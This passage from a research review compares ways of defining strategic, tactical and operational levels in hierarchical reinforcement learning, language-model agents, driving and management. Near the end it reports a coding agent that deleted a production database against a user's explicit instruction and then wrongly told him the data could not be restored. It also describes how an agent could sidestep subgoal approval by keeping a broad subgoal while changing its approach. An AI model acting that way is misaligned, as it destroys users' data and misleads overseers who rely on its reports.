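- Thirty-five people solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles, some of which had two equally short solutions. Seventeen people usually chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and seven usually chose the other.

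The first experiment is the most informative because people had to infer the bottleneck from local information. In the second and third, they regularly saw a map, so the results concern how people plan rather than how they discover structure. None of the four experiments can show that people follow the Bayesian criterion, since a simple preference for bottlenecks predicts the same choices. Solway and colleagues do not claim that people calculate the model evidence, and they note that the two approaches will sometimes disagree.

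Later work supports the idea that the hierarchy depends on the tasks as well as the map. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports experiments in which the distribution of tasks and rewards changed the hierarchies that people found, which could help or harm them on new tasks. Two people who know the same town can therefore divide it differently because they have run different errands there. To apply the criterion to a coding agent, an auditor would have to decide which jobs to include, and a month of bug reports might give different levels from a month of new features.

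### Parts that repeat

Wen, Precup and colleagues showed in 2020 that a hierarchy can make learning efficient when parts of a task repeat. They divide an MDP into smaller ones and treat two parts as the same kind if their transitions and rewards match. An agent that knows which parts match can pool its experience from all of them. They prove a regret bound for a learning algorithm that does this, and the gain is large when the task consists of a few small kinds of part that recur many times. When the parts have few exits, planning with options built from them also takes little compute, and under further conditions the resulting plan is close to optimal.

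Suppose a building has 100 rooms of 25 cells, and the agent has four moves. A flat agent has to learn the results of $100 \times 25 \times 4 = 10{,}000$ combinations of cell and move. The agent needs to learn only 100 combinations if all the rooms are alike, and 500 if there are five kinds of room.

Repetition and slow interaction are different properties. In the block chain, the eigenvalues are the same whether or not the four blocks resemble one another. A building with 100 different rooms has 100 clear regions but nothing to pool across them. For the coding agent, running the test suite and reading its output recurs in almost every job, so it makes a good part by the standard of repetition, although it lasts only four calls. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault may last much longer and never recur. Klissarov and colleagues cite the result among those that show the benefit of a suitable hierarchy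 when one is already provided. It explains why a good division helps, but not how to find one.

### More than two levels

Michon's scheme needs at least three levels, but most of these methods produce a single layer of options above the primitive actions. Solway and colleagues limited their search to two levels to keep the computation manageable, although their definition covers deeper hierarchies.

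*Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with as many layers as the designer wants. Each layer groups the states into connected regions, and each region of a higher layer consists of whole regions from the layer below. An option ends when the agent enters a different region of the option's layer, and the option's policy chooses among the options of the next layer down. In the block chain, the layers would be states, blocks and pairs. Arcudi and colleagues report large gains in learning speed on randomly generated grids, but they define the regions by hand from prior knowledge and leave automatic discovery to future work.

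According to Klissarov and colleagues, Evans and Şimşek (2023) try to find the levels by grouping states by modularity, and obtain several, each with its own time scale. Modularity is the proportion of moves that stay inside a group, minus the proportion expected if moves ignored the groups. For the four blocks of the chain, it is $0.949 - 4 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.699$. For the two pairs, it is $0.999 - 2 \times (1/2)^2 = 0.499$. An algorithm that merged groups only while modularity rose would stop at the blocks and not find the pairs, even though the agent crosses between the pairs only once in a thousand steps.

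Analysts can adjust for this with a resolution setting $r$, which multiplies the subtracted term. Lower values favour larger groups. The two pairs then score higher than both the four blocks and a single group whenever $r$ is between 0.002 and 0.2, a hundredfold range. If the chance of leaving a pair rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the pairs score highest only between 0.1 and 0.2, a twofold range. A division that scores highest over a wider range has a better claim to be a real level, but there is no definite cutoff.

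## What do options look like in language-model agents, and do separate levels help them?

Methods that find regions in a task need a list of its states and a record of the moves between them. A coding agent built on a language model has neither, because it works from a text that grows with every call and almost never repeats. Its designers usually let the model divide the task by writing subgoals in ordinary words. The options framework allows this because Sutton and colleagues proved their results without committing to any one approach to hierarchy or state abstraction. However, each part of the framework needs a counterpart in the text.

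### The parts of an option in a transcript

| Part of the formalism | Counterpart in a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Base step | One turn, in which the model writes a message with one action and the environment replies |
| State | The transcript so far, or as much of it as the model still sees |
| Option | A subgoal in words, such as "reproduce the crash" |
| Initiation set | Usually every state, since the model can write any subgoal at any time |
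| The option's policy | The model's choice of actions while it pursues that subgoal |
| Termination condition | The probability that the model declares a switch, that a sub-agent reports back, or that a budget of turns runs out |
| Policy over options | The model's choice of the next subgoal |

A turn of the coding agent contains one tool call. A designer could also count tokens, with the consequences described earlier. Writing a plan takes tokens but no extra turn, so deliberation adds no time when time is counted in turns, even though Harb and colleagues wanted to penalize the agent for it.

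Writing the current subgoal in the prompt can also make the flat policy Markov, because the next action then depends only on the prompt.

An option can also be a delegated task. A planner starts a second copy of the model, a sub-agent, with an instruction such as "write a fix" and waits for its report. This is call-and-return execution, and the planner's transcript grows by one report instead of thirty calls. If the report omits something that matters later, such as an overwritten log, the planner lacks information it needs, like a feudal manager whose view is too coarse. A twenty-turn limit works like the timeout discussed earlier but needs no extra counter, because the sub-agent's transcript already shows how many calls it has made.

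### Where the SMDP theorem stops applying

The theorem requires the options to be defined over an MDP, but an agent's transcript can miss changes in the state of the service, such as a colleague restarting the server between two calls. Park and Kwon (2026) therefore model each level of *Multi²*, a system with a separate planner and executor, as a partially observable MDP, in which observations may not reveal the whole state.

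A designer can avoid this difficulty by defining the state as the entire transcript. The process is then Markov, because the state includes everything the agent has seen. But no state occurs twice, so the agent can't average over several attempts from the same state, as tabular SMDP Q-learning does. It has to rely on a network that treats similar transcripts alike. And if the agent drops old text to save space, two different histories can look the same again.

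The theorem also fails if the designer defines the state as only the latest observation, because a model that still sees the whole transcript can react to events from before the option began.

Finally, the set of options has to be fixed. Limiting the length of subgoals makes their number finite, though enormous. Once training ends, the weights are frozen and the model follows a given subgoal with the same probabilities each time, so the set is fixed. During training, every update changes what the agent does when given a subgoal such as "reproduce the crash", so the effects of the planner's subgoals keep changing, as they do for a feudal manager whose worker is still learning.

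### Credit for planning, switching and acting

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the options framework into the format of the model's messages. In every turn, one model writes SWITCH or KEEP, then its current subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. The probability of SWITCH is a learned termination condition that applies at every turn, so the higher level can always interrupt. Both levels share the same weights.

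Training uses two value estimates. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect if it writes a new subgoal in state $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s, o)$ is what it can expect while pursuing subgoal $o$. The decision to switch or keep gets the credit

$$(q - \beta)\,\bigl[V^{\text{high}}(s) - V^{\text{low}}(s, o)\bigr],$$

where $q$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and $\beta$ is the probability that the model would write SWITCH. The bracket is the comparison from the interruption theorem. After six failed attempts to reproduce the crash, a new subgoal is worth 0.5 to the coding agent and the old one 0.43. If $\beta = 0.3$, SWITCH earns $0.7 \times 0.07 = 0.049$ and KEEP earns $-0.3 \times 0.07 = -0.021$, so training makes a switch more likely there.

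For the choice of subgoal, the method treats everything between two switches as one step. If the agent wrote the subgoal on turn $b$ and replaced it on turn $b'$, the basic unit of credit is

$$r_b + \gamma r_{b+1} + \dots + \gamma^{b'-b-1} r_{b'-1} + \gamma^{b'-b}\, V^{\text{high}}(s_{b'}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_b),$$

which has the same form as the error in SMDP Q-learning. An attempt that reproduces the crash on call 6 yields $0.99^6 \times 0.718 - 0.62 \approx 0.06$, and one that times out on call 20 yields $0.99^{20} \times 0.5 - 0.62 \approx -0.21$. The actions in between get credit turn by turn. The last of them also counts the value of the state it leaves for the next subgoal, which ties the two levels together.

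All of this credit comes from the task reward. The agent earns nothing for reaching its own subgoals, so HiPER has options but no manager in the feudal sense.

Training didn't collapse in either of the ways that option-critic can. Peng and colleagues report that the agent switched subgoals more often early in training and later kept them for several turns, even though switching carried no penalty. One likely reason is that $V^{\text{high}}$ averages over the subgoals the model proposes, so it can fall below the value of the current subgoal, and training can then favour KEEP.

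The HiPER experiments used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With HiPER, the larger model completed 97.4% of the ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 82.8% and 68.7% for flat PPO. GiGPO, the strongest flat method, credits single steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state, and it reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER's largest gain over GiGPO was on tasks where the agent had to fetch two objects one after the other (95.5% against 79.2%). HiPER also reached 80% on ALFWorld in about 50 training steps, compared with roughly 140 for PPO.

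### Separating the format from the training

These comparisons change two things at once, because HiPER has both a new message format and a new way of assigning credit. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained the flat methods with the subgoal format. The following success rates on ALFWorld are for the smaller model:

| Training method | Ordinary format | Subgoal format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
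| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

Writing subgoals hurt the untrained model, helped PPO a great deal, helped GiGPO a little, and made no real difference to GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Going from PPO to HiPER adds 27.1 points, 13.1 from the subgoal format and 14.0 from the credit assignment. But GiGPO without subgoals beat PPO with them, so more detailed credit assignment can help a flat method more than writing subgoals does. The 4.2-point gap between GiGPO and HiPER is less certain than the other gains, because each method had three training runs and GiGPO's result varied by 3.6 points between runs.

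*HiPER* includes a theorem about when the credit scheme should help. Under simplifying assumptions such as exact value estimates, the credit for individual actions varies no more than in flat training. It varies strictly less, which makes learning steadier, if the subgoals and switches carry information about future reward that the state alone does not. Of the 550 billion ways to divide a repair, those that cut one flat policy at arbitrary points carry no such information, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain from them. This is a reason to prefer some divisions over others, although which ones are better depends on how the agent behaves under each subgoal.

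*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser analogy with options. Its agent answers questions about scientific papers by searching a database. It first writes a draft, which is a short plan of actions, and then carries it out step by step. The draft takes the place of the option's policy. The method has no explicit initiation set or termination condition, and the model decides when it has enough information to answer. One model acts as both levels, and in training the draft is the beginning of its response, so the higher level decides only once per question.

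Their training method, DFPO, gives separate credit to the draft and to the rest of the response. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and its draft earns that reward multiplied by a quality score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. If the answer is wrong, the draft receives the same credit as the rest. The printed formula for the quality score is an average log-probability, which is never positive, but the theory assumes a score between 0 and 1, so the implementation presumably rescales it.

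Wang and colleagues also ran the flat methods with and without drafts. The table gives the average scores of their 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions:

| Training after imitation | AirQA-Real, no drafts | AirQA-Real, drafts | SciDQA, no drafts | SciDQA, drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 25.5 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| GRPO for many turns | 21.2 | 24.8 | 46.1 | 45.7 |
| DAPO | 23.1 | 25.9 | 47.1 | 46.5 |
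| DFPO | not applicable | 25.3 | not applicable | 48.3 |

Under both flat methods, drafts raised the score on AirQA-Real by about three points and lowered it slightly on SciDQA. Separate credit for drafts also had mixed effects on accuracy. When DFPO lacked either the rule for wrong answers just described or a more careful grader, it scored below DAPO with drafts on both datasets, so dividing the credit was not enough by itself.

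The clearer gain was in the number of turns. Compared with an agent trained by imitation without drafts, the draft-writing agent used 13.4% fewer turns after imitation training and 31.3% fewer after DFPO. It was also more likely to finish within the turn limit instead of repeating a search that had already failed. A plan in the prompt seems to help a small model stop searching when it would otherwise get stuck.

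### One model or two

Multi² comes closest to the planner–executor arrangement. Its planner and executor share a pretrained model, but each has its own adapter (a small set of extra weights), and only one adapter is active at a time. The planner learns by imitating expert subgoals. The executor learns from recorded interactions and then from its own attempts. When the executor achieves the subgoal or the attempt ends, it returns control to the planner, which writes the next subgoal.

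Park and Kwon report that their method, using an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 67.6% on familiar types of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks. Glider, an earlier hierarchical system, scored 60.5%, and a single model trained with GRPO scored 25.8%. On unfamiliar types of tasks, Glider scored 34.4%, Park and Kwon's method scored 30.7%, and the GRPO-trained model scored 4.6%.

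The flat baseline for Multi² looks much weaker than the one in *HiPER*. On ALFWorld, Park and Kwon report 7.5% for GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Peng and colleagues report 71.1% for GRPO with a Qwen model half that size. The papers differ in training and test conditions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a gap of more than sixty points suggests that a well-trained flat agent could have come much closer to the 61.4% that Multi² scored with the 3-billion-parameter model.

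Park and Kwon also compared Multi² with a flat version that went straight from the task description to an action. The hierarchical version had a clearly higher median score, and they conclude that their reinforcement learning method doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the hierarchical agent had also learned from expert subgoals, which the flat agent couldn't use, so the higher score could have come from the division into levels or from the extra instruction.

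Other variants support giving each role its own training. A shared adapter did worse than separate ones. The worst arrangement trained the planner by reinforcement learning and the executor by imitation, the reverse of the proposed one. When both learned by imitation, the median was competitive but the agent failed more often.

HiPER and Multi² suggest that levels don't require separate components, although separate weights may help. Separating the components matters more for oversight. An operator can deny Multi²'s planner access to tools, but HiPER's planner and executor write the same message. The operator could still hold back each message that contains SWITCH until a person has approved the new subgoal. Unlike a log of tool calls, HiPER's transcript shows where the model declares a boundary. But if a subgoal is worded broadly, the model can change its approach without declaring one.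 For example, if the subgoal is "get the service running again", the coding agent can write KEEP while it abandons the repair and rolls the service back.

### Options that a language model only names

A language model can also help with options that it doesn't carry out. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) use Q-learning for low-level control and a conventional planning program to order the options. The language model labels each option by what it changed. In Office World, a grid where the agent fetches coffee and mail, four yes-or-no values record whether the agent holds or has delivered each item. If an option takes the agent from holding coffee to having delivered it, the model labels it as a trip from coffee to office.

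When a new option gets the same label as a stored one that succeeds reliably, the agent reuses the stored policy instead of learning again. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model gave the same label to moving from the right ladder to the middle ladder with the key and without it. This is state abstraction by language, since the agent ignores whether it holds the key when making this move. Dietterich's conditions for MAXQ ensure that an ignored feature is irrelevant, but a matching label doesn't. If a door on the way opened only with the key, the two options would need different labels.

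The agent learned new tasks in Office World faster than SORL, an earlier system that uses options but no language model. Yao and colleagues did not compare it with a flat agent in these experiments, so the results concern the reuse of skills more than the value of having levels. An option ends when one of the yes-or-no values changes, not when the language model decides it should, and the designers wrote the list of values by hand.

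### What older experiments credited to exploration

Researchers had already found that some apparent benefits of hierarchy come from other sources. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) tested options on a four-room grid, where agents started in the upper left room and had to reach a goal near the lower right corner. Three agents used ordinary Q-learning for 20 episodes. One then continued unchanged. Another received options for reaching the four doorways. It learned the options' policies by experience replay, which means updating its estimates again from stored experience. The third replayed the same experience for the whole task, with the same number of updates but no options.

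Averaged over 50 runs, the agent with options did much better than plain Q-learning, but so did the agent that only replayed its experience. Jong and colleagues conclude that many demonstrations of discovered options may have shown only the benefit of replay. *HiPER* uses the same kind of control experiment when it trains flat methods with the subgoal format.

Jong and colleagues then let an agent learn its four doorway options at the same time as the main task. The agent had the right subgoals from the start but took substantially longer to reach the goal than plain Q-learning. They attribute this mainly to the options' effect on early exploration, not to the options' policies still changing. For example, an agent that keeps running to doorways may spend little time near a corner.

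Nachum and colleagues, in their 2019 experiments with simulated four-legged robots, separated four explanations for the success of hierarchy:

- Learning is easier because the higher level takes fewer, longer steps.
- Exploration is better because the agent keeps to one course for several steps.
- Learning is easier because goals such as positions predict reward better than the forces at the robot's joints.
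- Exploration is better because the agent tries out different positions instead of different joint forces.

A random walk shows the benefit of keeping to one course. An agent that takes 100 steps, each left or right at random, typically ends about 10 steps from its start. If it picks a new random direction only every ten steps, it typically ends about 32 steps away.

The robots had to walk through a maze, push a block out of the way, or push a block to a target, with and without a maze. HIRO and a system based on options did well, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps. Nachum and colleagues first varied how long HIRO kept the same goal while it gathered experience. Longer intervals helped on three of the four tasks, but HIRO often did much better than the flat agents even when it set a new goal at every step, so time scale alone didn't account for the difference.

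They then trained a flat "shadow" agent on the experience the hierarchical agent had gathered. On every task except the simple maze, the shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one, as long as it learned from the rewards of several steps at once (three worked best). The hierarchical agent's main advantage was therefore the experience it collected. Nachum and colleagues also designed two simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy. Flat agents using these methods performed nearly as well as the hierarchical agents, without learning from their experience. They limit their conclusions to the tasks they studied.

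### Time scale, subgoal or credit

For the three language-model systems that write subgoals or plans, we don't yet know how much of the benefit comes from better exploration, which the shadow agent tested for robots. The main comparisons in these papers train each agent on its own attempts, so they don't separate exploration from other explanations. A test similar to the shadow agent would train a flat agent on HiPER's transcripts with the subgoals removed. If it matched HiPER, the subgoals would have helped mostly by producing good attempts to learn from. Exploration may matter less here than it did for the robots, because a pretrained model rarely starts with random actions. But an agent that keeps repeating a failed search is also exploring badly, and PaperGuide's drafts reduced this repetition.

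Explicit subgoals and credit assignment have the best support. The format helped PPO but not GRPO, so its value depends on the training method. HiPER outperformed PPO in the same format, which is the cleanest evidence among the 2026 results that training should treat levels differently. However, its lead over GiGPO, which has no levels, was much smaller.

Nobody has isolated the effect of separate time scales in these systems. HiPER's agent learns how long to keep a subgoal, and PaperGuide writes one plan per question. Neither paper reports training an agent with a new subgoal forced on every turn and nothing else changed, as *When Do Options Help?* did for options on a grid. In HiPER, such a test would also change how credit is assigned, because a subgoal that lasts one turn gets credit over the same interval as an action. HiPER's gain may therefore depend on subgoals that last several turns.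 If so, the longer interval would help by improving the training signal, and the trained agent might do as well with a flat policy.

The evidence also comes from small models. HiPER, PaperGuide and Multi² all train models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on simulated tasks. Klissarov and colleagues describe hierarchy as a way for an agent to give up some performance in exchange for learning from less data. If so, the gains could shrink in a model that already handles long sequences of actions well. Park and Kwon tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that performance changed little with size on familiar tasks and improved steadily on unfamiliar ones. However, they did not include a flat agent at each size, so their results don't show whether the gain from hierarchy depends on model size.

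## Does duration separate strategic, tactical and operational decisions?

Michon's levels are usually given time scales, from milliseconds for operational control to minutes or hours for strategic decisions. Duration is an attractive criterion because it is easy to measure and because writers in unrelated fields also describe higher-level decisions as slower. The Strategy Bridge's *Cosmic Thinking* (2017) notes that tactical decisions in direct combat may come seconds apart, and that decisions slow down at higher levels of command. However, the military places the operational level between the tactical and the strategic, whereas in Michon's model of driving it is the lowest of the three. A rule that matched each name to a duration in one field would therefore mislabel decisions in the other.

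Ribbonfarm's *Strategy, Tactics, Operations and Doctrine* (2007), a tutorial on these terms, argues against treating levels as nested time horizons, because someone can always add a larger hierarchy with longer horizons around the first, which changes every label. The options framework also allows this, since "repair the service" can become one choice within a longer option.

Anyone who uses duration to separate levels must specify what they are timing. Hollnagel and colleagues give typical durations for their four levels of driving. Tracking takes less than a second, regulating takes a second to a minute, and monitoring takes ten minutes to the whole journey. But targeting, the top level, where the driver sets the destination, takes only minutes. Duration increases through the first three levels but not at the fourth, because choosing a goal is usually quicker than pursuing it.

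Tanida and Pöppel avoid this problem because they distinguish levels by how far ahead the driver anticipates. Their strategic level covers the drive from its beginning to the final goal, so it has the longest window even if the driver chose the goal quickly. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor similarly sets how far ahead an agent looks, but it doesn't have to differ between levels. Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agent performed best when its two levels had horizons of about the same length.

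### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Elliott Jaques, a consultant to the British metal-parts firm Glacier Metals, developed the most ambitious version of the duration criterion in the 1950s and 1960s. He wanted a measure of responsibility that could settle disputes about pay. Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, reconstruct his argument and report their own attempts to apply it in factories around San Francisco.

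Jaques divided work into prescribed and discretionary parts. A foreman who sends a new worker to buy a wrench can prescribe the size, price range, shop and route, and can check each afterwards. If the foreman can't specify the wrench exactly, the buyer has to use judgement, and the foreman must send someone more experienced. Nobody can measure judgement directly. But managers and workers associate discretion with being left alone, so Jaques used how long a person works without correction as an index of discretion.

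In Jaques's original version, this time-span ends when slightly substandard judgement would have accumulated enough for the manager to notice. Suppose a manager expects a clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day, and the clerk checks 28 or 29. After two working weeks the clerk has checked about 285 instead of 300 or more, and the shortfall only then begins to show. The time-span is therefore about two weeks, even if the manager walks past the desk every morning. Similarly, a user might read the coding agent's messages daily and still need a month of bug reports to discover that its testing is a little careless.

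Jaques later simplified the method. An analyst now measures each task from its assignment to its target completion date, and the longest task that a manager assigns to a role sets the role's level. *Readings in Global Organization Design* defines time-span as the length of this longest task.

Three kinds of evidence support the measure. Time-spans rise with rank. People whose jobs differ in content but have similar time-spans name similar amounts as fair pay, apparently even in different countries. Irregular time-spans also tend to occur where an organisation has conflicts over roles. Jaques also claimed that the difficulty of work jumps at time-spans of 3 months and of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, and that people in many countries agree on where the jumps fall. If he was right, duration would determine the number of levels, which none of the formal accounts of hierarchy does.

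### Where the measurement fails

Laner and colleagues found the method least reliable in jobs where a supervisor hands out one task after another. Equally competent analysts got different readings for the same jobs, and Laner and colleagues knew of no analyst who was completely confident in their own results there. Opinions about fair pay also varied most among these jobs, which undermines the main evidence for the measure. Laner and colleagues thought the method was more promising for managers, partly because it had no competitors.

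One omitted task can greatly change the measured level of a job, because the level depends on the longest task. Jaques described a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all for planning and new equipment. Laner and colleagues found no task in the daily running of a plant that took longer than a year and a half. Planning takes up little of a manager's time, so an interviewee could easily forget to mention it, and the measured level would then fall by 70%, from five years to a year and a half.

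The result also depends on how managers describe the work. When asked what they assign, they tended to give answers such as "to sell our product", which has no end point and therefore no time-span. The analyst had to press for something like "train a set number of operators this year to the department's minimum standard". Calendar time means the same to everyone, so the measure avoids the problem of the three logs, where the same repair had different lengths when counted in tokens, tool calls and messages. But a task's time-span, like an option's duration, still depends on where someone draws the task's boundaries.

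For AI agents, the more basic difficulty is that Jaques ranked roles rather than decisions. A plant manager with a five-year task holds a five-year role even while signing a delivery note. The coding agent has a single role, so this measure can't distinguish its choice between repair and rollback from its choice of which file to open. The repair also takes only minutes, which is far below the first of Jaques's jumps. He explained those jumps by the mental capacity people need for long tasks, and there is no obvious reason for software to have the same ones.

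Crossman, one of Laner's co-authors, proposed measuring the total resources, rather than time alone, that a manager lets a subordinate commit before checking how well they are being used. These include staff time, equipment and supplies. By this measure, an agent with access to the live database would rank above one confined to a test copy, even if a person reviewed both every hour. Laner and colleagues considered the method unfinished and thought it might need time-span measurements to validate it.

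### Anthony's division by kind of decision

Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, divided planning and control in business without relying on duration, and expanded the scheme into a book the following year. He distinguished three processes:

- Strategic planning decides on changes in an organisation's objectives, in the resources for attaining them, and in the policies that govern those resources.
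- Management control ensures that managers obtain and use resources effectively and efficiently within that framework.
- Technical control, which the book calls operational control, does the same for activities where people can work out the best use of resources, at least approximately.

Buying a subsidiary is strategic planning, drawing up next year's budget is management control, and reordering stock by formula is technical control. Anthony lists twelve contrasts between strategic planning and management control, and the time period is only one of them. The time period of strategic planning "tends to be long", but the planning is also irregular, because opportunities don't arise on a schedule, whereas management control follows a calendar.

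In one of Anthony's examples, duration does not determine level. A company's long-range plan may cover several years, but he assigns it to management control if it only sets out the expected consequences of decisions already taken. The strategic decision may have taken much less time.

Technical control covers decisions on which reasonable people would accept the result of a calculation. If a company knows the demand for an item and the costs of storing it, making it and running out of it, it can calculate how much to stock. No formula shows how much legal advice the company should buy, so the legal department needs management control. The boundary between the two levels moves as methods improve. Anthony notes that factories had begun to use linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best allocation, to set production schedules that foremen had once set by intuition. Scheduling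 moved from management control to technical control, although the schedules covered the same number of days as before.

This division is awkward to apply to reinforcement learning. The coding agent described earlier valued an attempted repair at 0.62 and an immediate rollback at 0.5. Choosing between them is strategic in Michon's pattern. But if everyone accepts the probabilities and rewards used to compute those values, the choice is technical control in Anthony's scheme, because it follows from a calculation. The remaining judgement is how much a rollback should be worth compared with a successful repair, and the person who wrote the reward already made it by setting the rollback at half.

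The formal accounts of hierarchy have no counterpart to strategic planning in Anthony's sense, in which an organisation changes its own objectives. The reward in an MDP is given, so nothing the agent does inside a fully specified MDP changes the objectives. A feudal manager comes closest to strategic planning because it sets the worker's goals, but it can't revise its own goals. Judgement is still needed when people dispute the model, as they usually would for a real service.

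His boundaries aren't sharp either, and he conceded that one process "shades into another". A 1997 review of research on management control, as summarized by Martin, describes the separation as artificial. In 2001, a new edition of Anthony's own textbook separated strategy formation from strategic planning and extended management control to cover strategic planning.

### Quick decisions with large consequences

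In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out and had told it to make no changes. An action like this can take one command, yet it is less routine than watching a log for eight hours in case an error appears.

Someone who wants to rank these activities by duration has at least three clocks available for an AI agent. The table adds the thirty calls of writing a fix, with assumed times for each activity:

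| Activity | Tool calls | Elapsed time | Time a skilled person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the production database | 1 | 1 second | under a minute |
| Write the fix | 30 | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Watch the log, checking every minute | 480 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Watch the log with one call that waits for an error | 1 | 8 hours | 5 minutes to set an alarm |

The clocks give different results for most of the table. Watching the log counts as 480 steps or one, depending on how the agent does it. A person takes longer to write the fix than to set an alarm, but writing the fix takes much less elapsed time than the watching that follows. Deleting the database is the shortest activity, or ties for shortest, on every clock, so no threshold on any clock can put the deletion on a higher level than the log-watching. A threshold gives the same wrong answer under every description here, unlike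 in the example of the three logs, where the answer changed with the description.

In an MDP, the value of the resulting state reflects how much the deletion matters. Suppose a working service yields a reward of 0.01 per call indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its value is $0.01/(1 - 0.99) = 1$. A call that permanently destroys the service reduces this value to 0, while a call that reads a file leaves it at 1. Both calls last one base step, so they have the same duration in the SMDP.

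Timing a decision's consequences instead of the decision itself separates the levels poorly. It puts the database deletion near the top, since the loss may affect a company for years, but it does the same for a stray comment in a file that nobody edits again. How long a consequence lasts also depends on what people do next. Replit's agent told Lemkin that his data could not be restored, and he then restored it. The criterion has then become whether someone can undo the decision rather than how long it took.

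Driving has similar cases. A passenger can enter a destination in a few seconds, but SAE International still classes the choice as strategic and excludes it from the driving task. Keeping the car in its lane for three hours remains operational. Duration does matter elsewhere in J3016, where a feature counts as driving automation only if it acts on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count because it acts only for a moment, although it works the same brakes as a cruise control that runs for an hour. Here duration determines whether the automation grades apply, while the level of control is the same in both cases.

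### METR's time horizon

A well-known measure of AI capability also uses human working time, the third clock in the table. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need, not by how long the model takes.

A model's time horizon and the duration of its longest option measure different things. An option's duration is the number of base steps between its start and its end. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people four hours in seven minutes and forty calls. It could do so with or without a planner, subgoals or any other hierarchy, so even a flat agent has a time horizon.

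The horizon also describes a model's performance across many tasks and doesn't classify individual decisions. If a new version of the coding agent had twice the horizon, the choice between repair and rollback would be just as strategic or tactical as before. Within a task that takes a person four hours, the model makes both strategic and tactical choices.

METR's measure is closer to Jaques's, since both give the length of whole tasks in human time. But a time-span records the work that a manager has entrusted to someone, while a time horizon estimates the work that a model can complete at a stated success rate. If an operator gave a month-long task to a model with a four-hour horizon, the time-span would far exceed the horizon. That gap is a reason to check the work more often, but it doesn't show which decisions to check.

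### Autonomy scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The levels are not based on time, although people often describe an autonomous agent as one that works for hours unattended. At the approver level, for example, the agent consults the user only when it meets something it may not settle alone. An agent could stay at this level for three minutes or three weeks.

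The J3016 grades similarly depend on which parts of driving the system performs and who takes over when it can't continue. At Level 3, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks a person to take over, but this duration is there to give the person time to respond and isn't used to rank decisions.

A role-based scale doesn't show which levels of control the person keeps. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, estimated how many skills, rules and kinds of knowledge a newly licensed driver needs at each grade of automation. They estimated 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 kinds of knowledge without automation, and 114, 250 and 81 at Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed under supervision. At Level 2 the driver uses slightly fewer skills but has more unfamiliar situations to understand. The counts come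 from driving-test standards, traffic law and training courses, with some inference where research was missing, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the numbers. An approval rule for software agents could have a similar effect, since a person who no longer makes the tool calls may find it harder to judge the plan.

### Six criteria and the four tests

Five criteria other than duration could separate the levels. Three have come up in the formal accounts: the calling order, authority over goals, and the information each level sees. The other two are the right to interrupt and the reversibility of consequences.

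If levels are defined by the right to interrupt, one activity is above another when it can stop the other early. This matches the ordinary idea of being in charge, but it fails for the decisions where being in charge matters most, because an action that lasts one base step cannot be interrupted. If the base step is a tool call, nobody can interrupt the deletion, but if it is a token, a supervisor could stop the agent halfway through writing the command. The criterion therefore depends on the base step, much as duration does.

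Reversibility does well on the tests because it depends on a decision's effects on the world, not on how the agent is organised. Whether a database has a working backup doesn't depend on the log format, and an outsider can check by trying to restore it on a separate machine. But reversibility doesn't match the traditional levels very well. The coding agent's strategic choice of repair is easy to reverse, because the agent can abandon it after six calls. Sending a customer a misspelt email is irreversible but hardly matters. Reversibility may be a better guide to which decisions need approval than to which are strategic.

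Together, the formal accounts define five of the six criteria. The options framework defines duration and interruption. Feudal reinforcement learning defines authority over goals and, in its original form, what information each level receives. MAXQ defines the calling order and gives exact conditions under which a subtask can ignore information.

Options, feudal reinforcement learning and MAXQ don't define reversibility. It could be defined using the transition probabilities of the underlying MDP. For example, a move from $s$ to $s'$ could count as reversible if some policy is certain to lead from $s'$ back to $s$. But if the state includes the transcript or the time, the agent can never return to exactly the same state. Someone then has to decide which differences between states to ignore, including whether to ignore an hour's lost sales.

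The scores below show how each criterion performs on the four tests. They measure how well the criterion works as a rule, not how closely it fits the ordinary meaning of "strategic".

| Criterion | Covers every decision | Survives a change of base step | Fixes the number of levels | Can be checked from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
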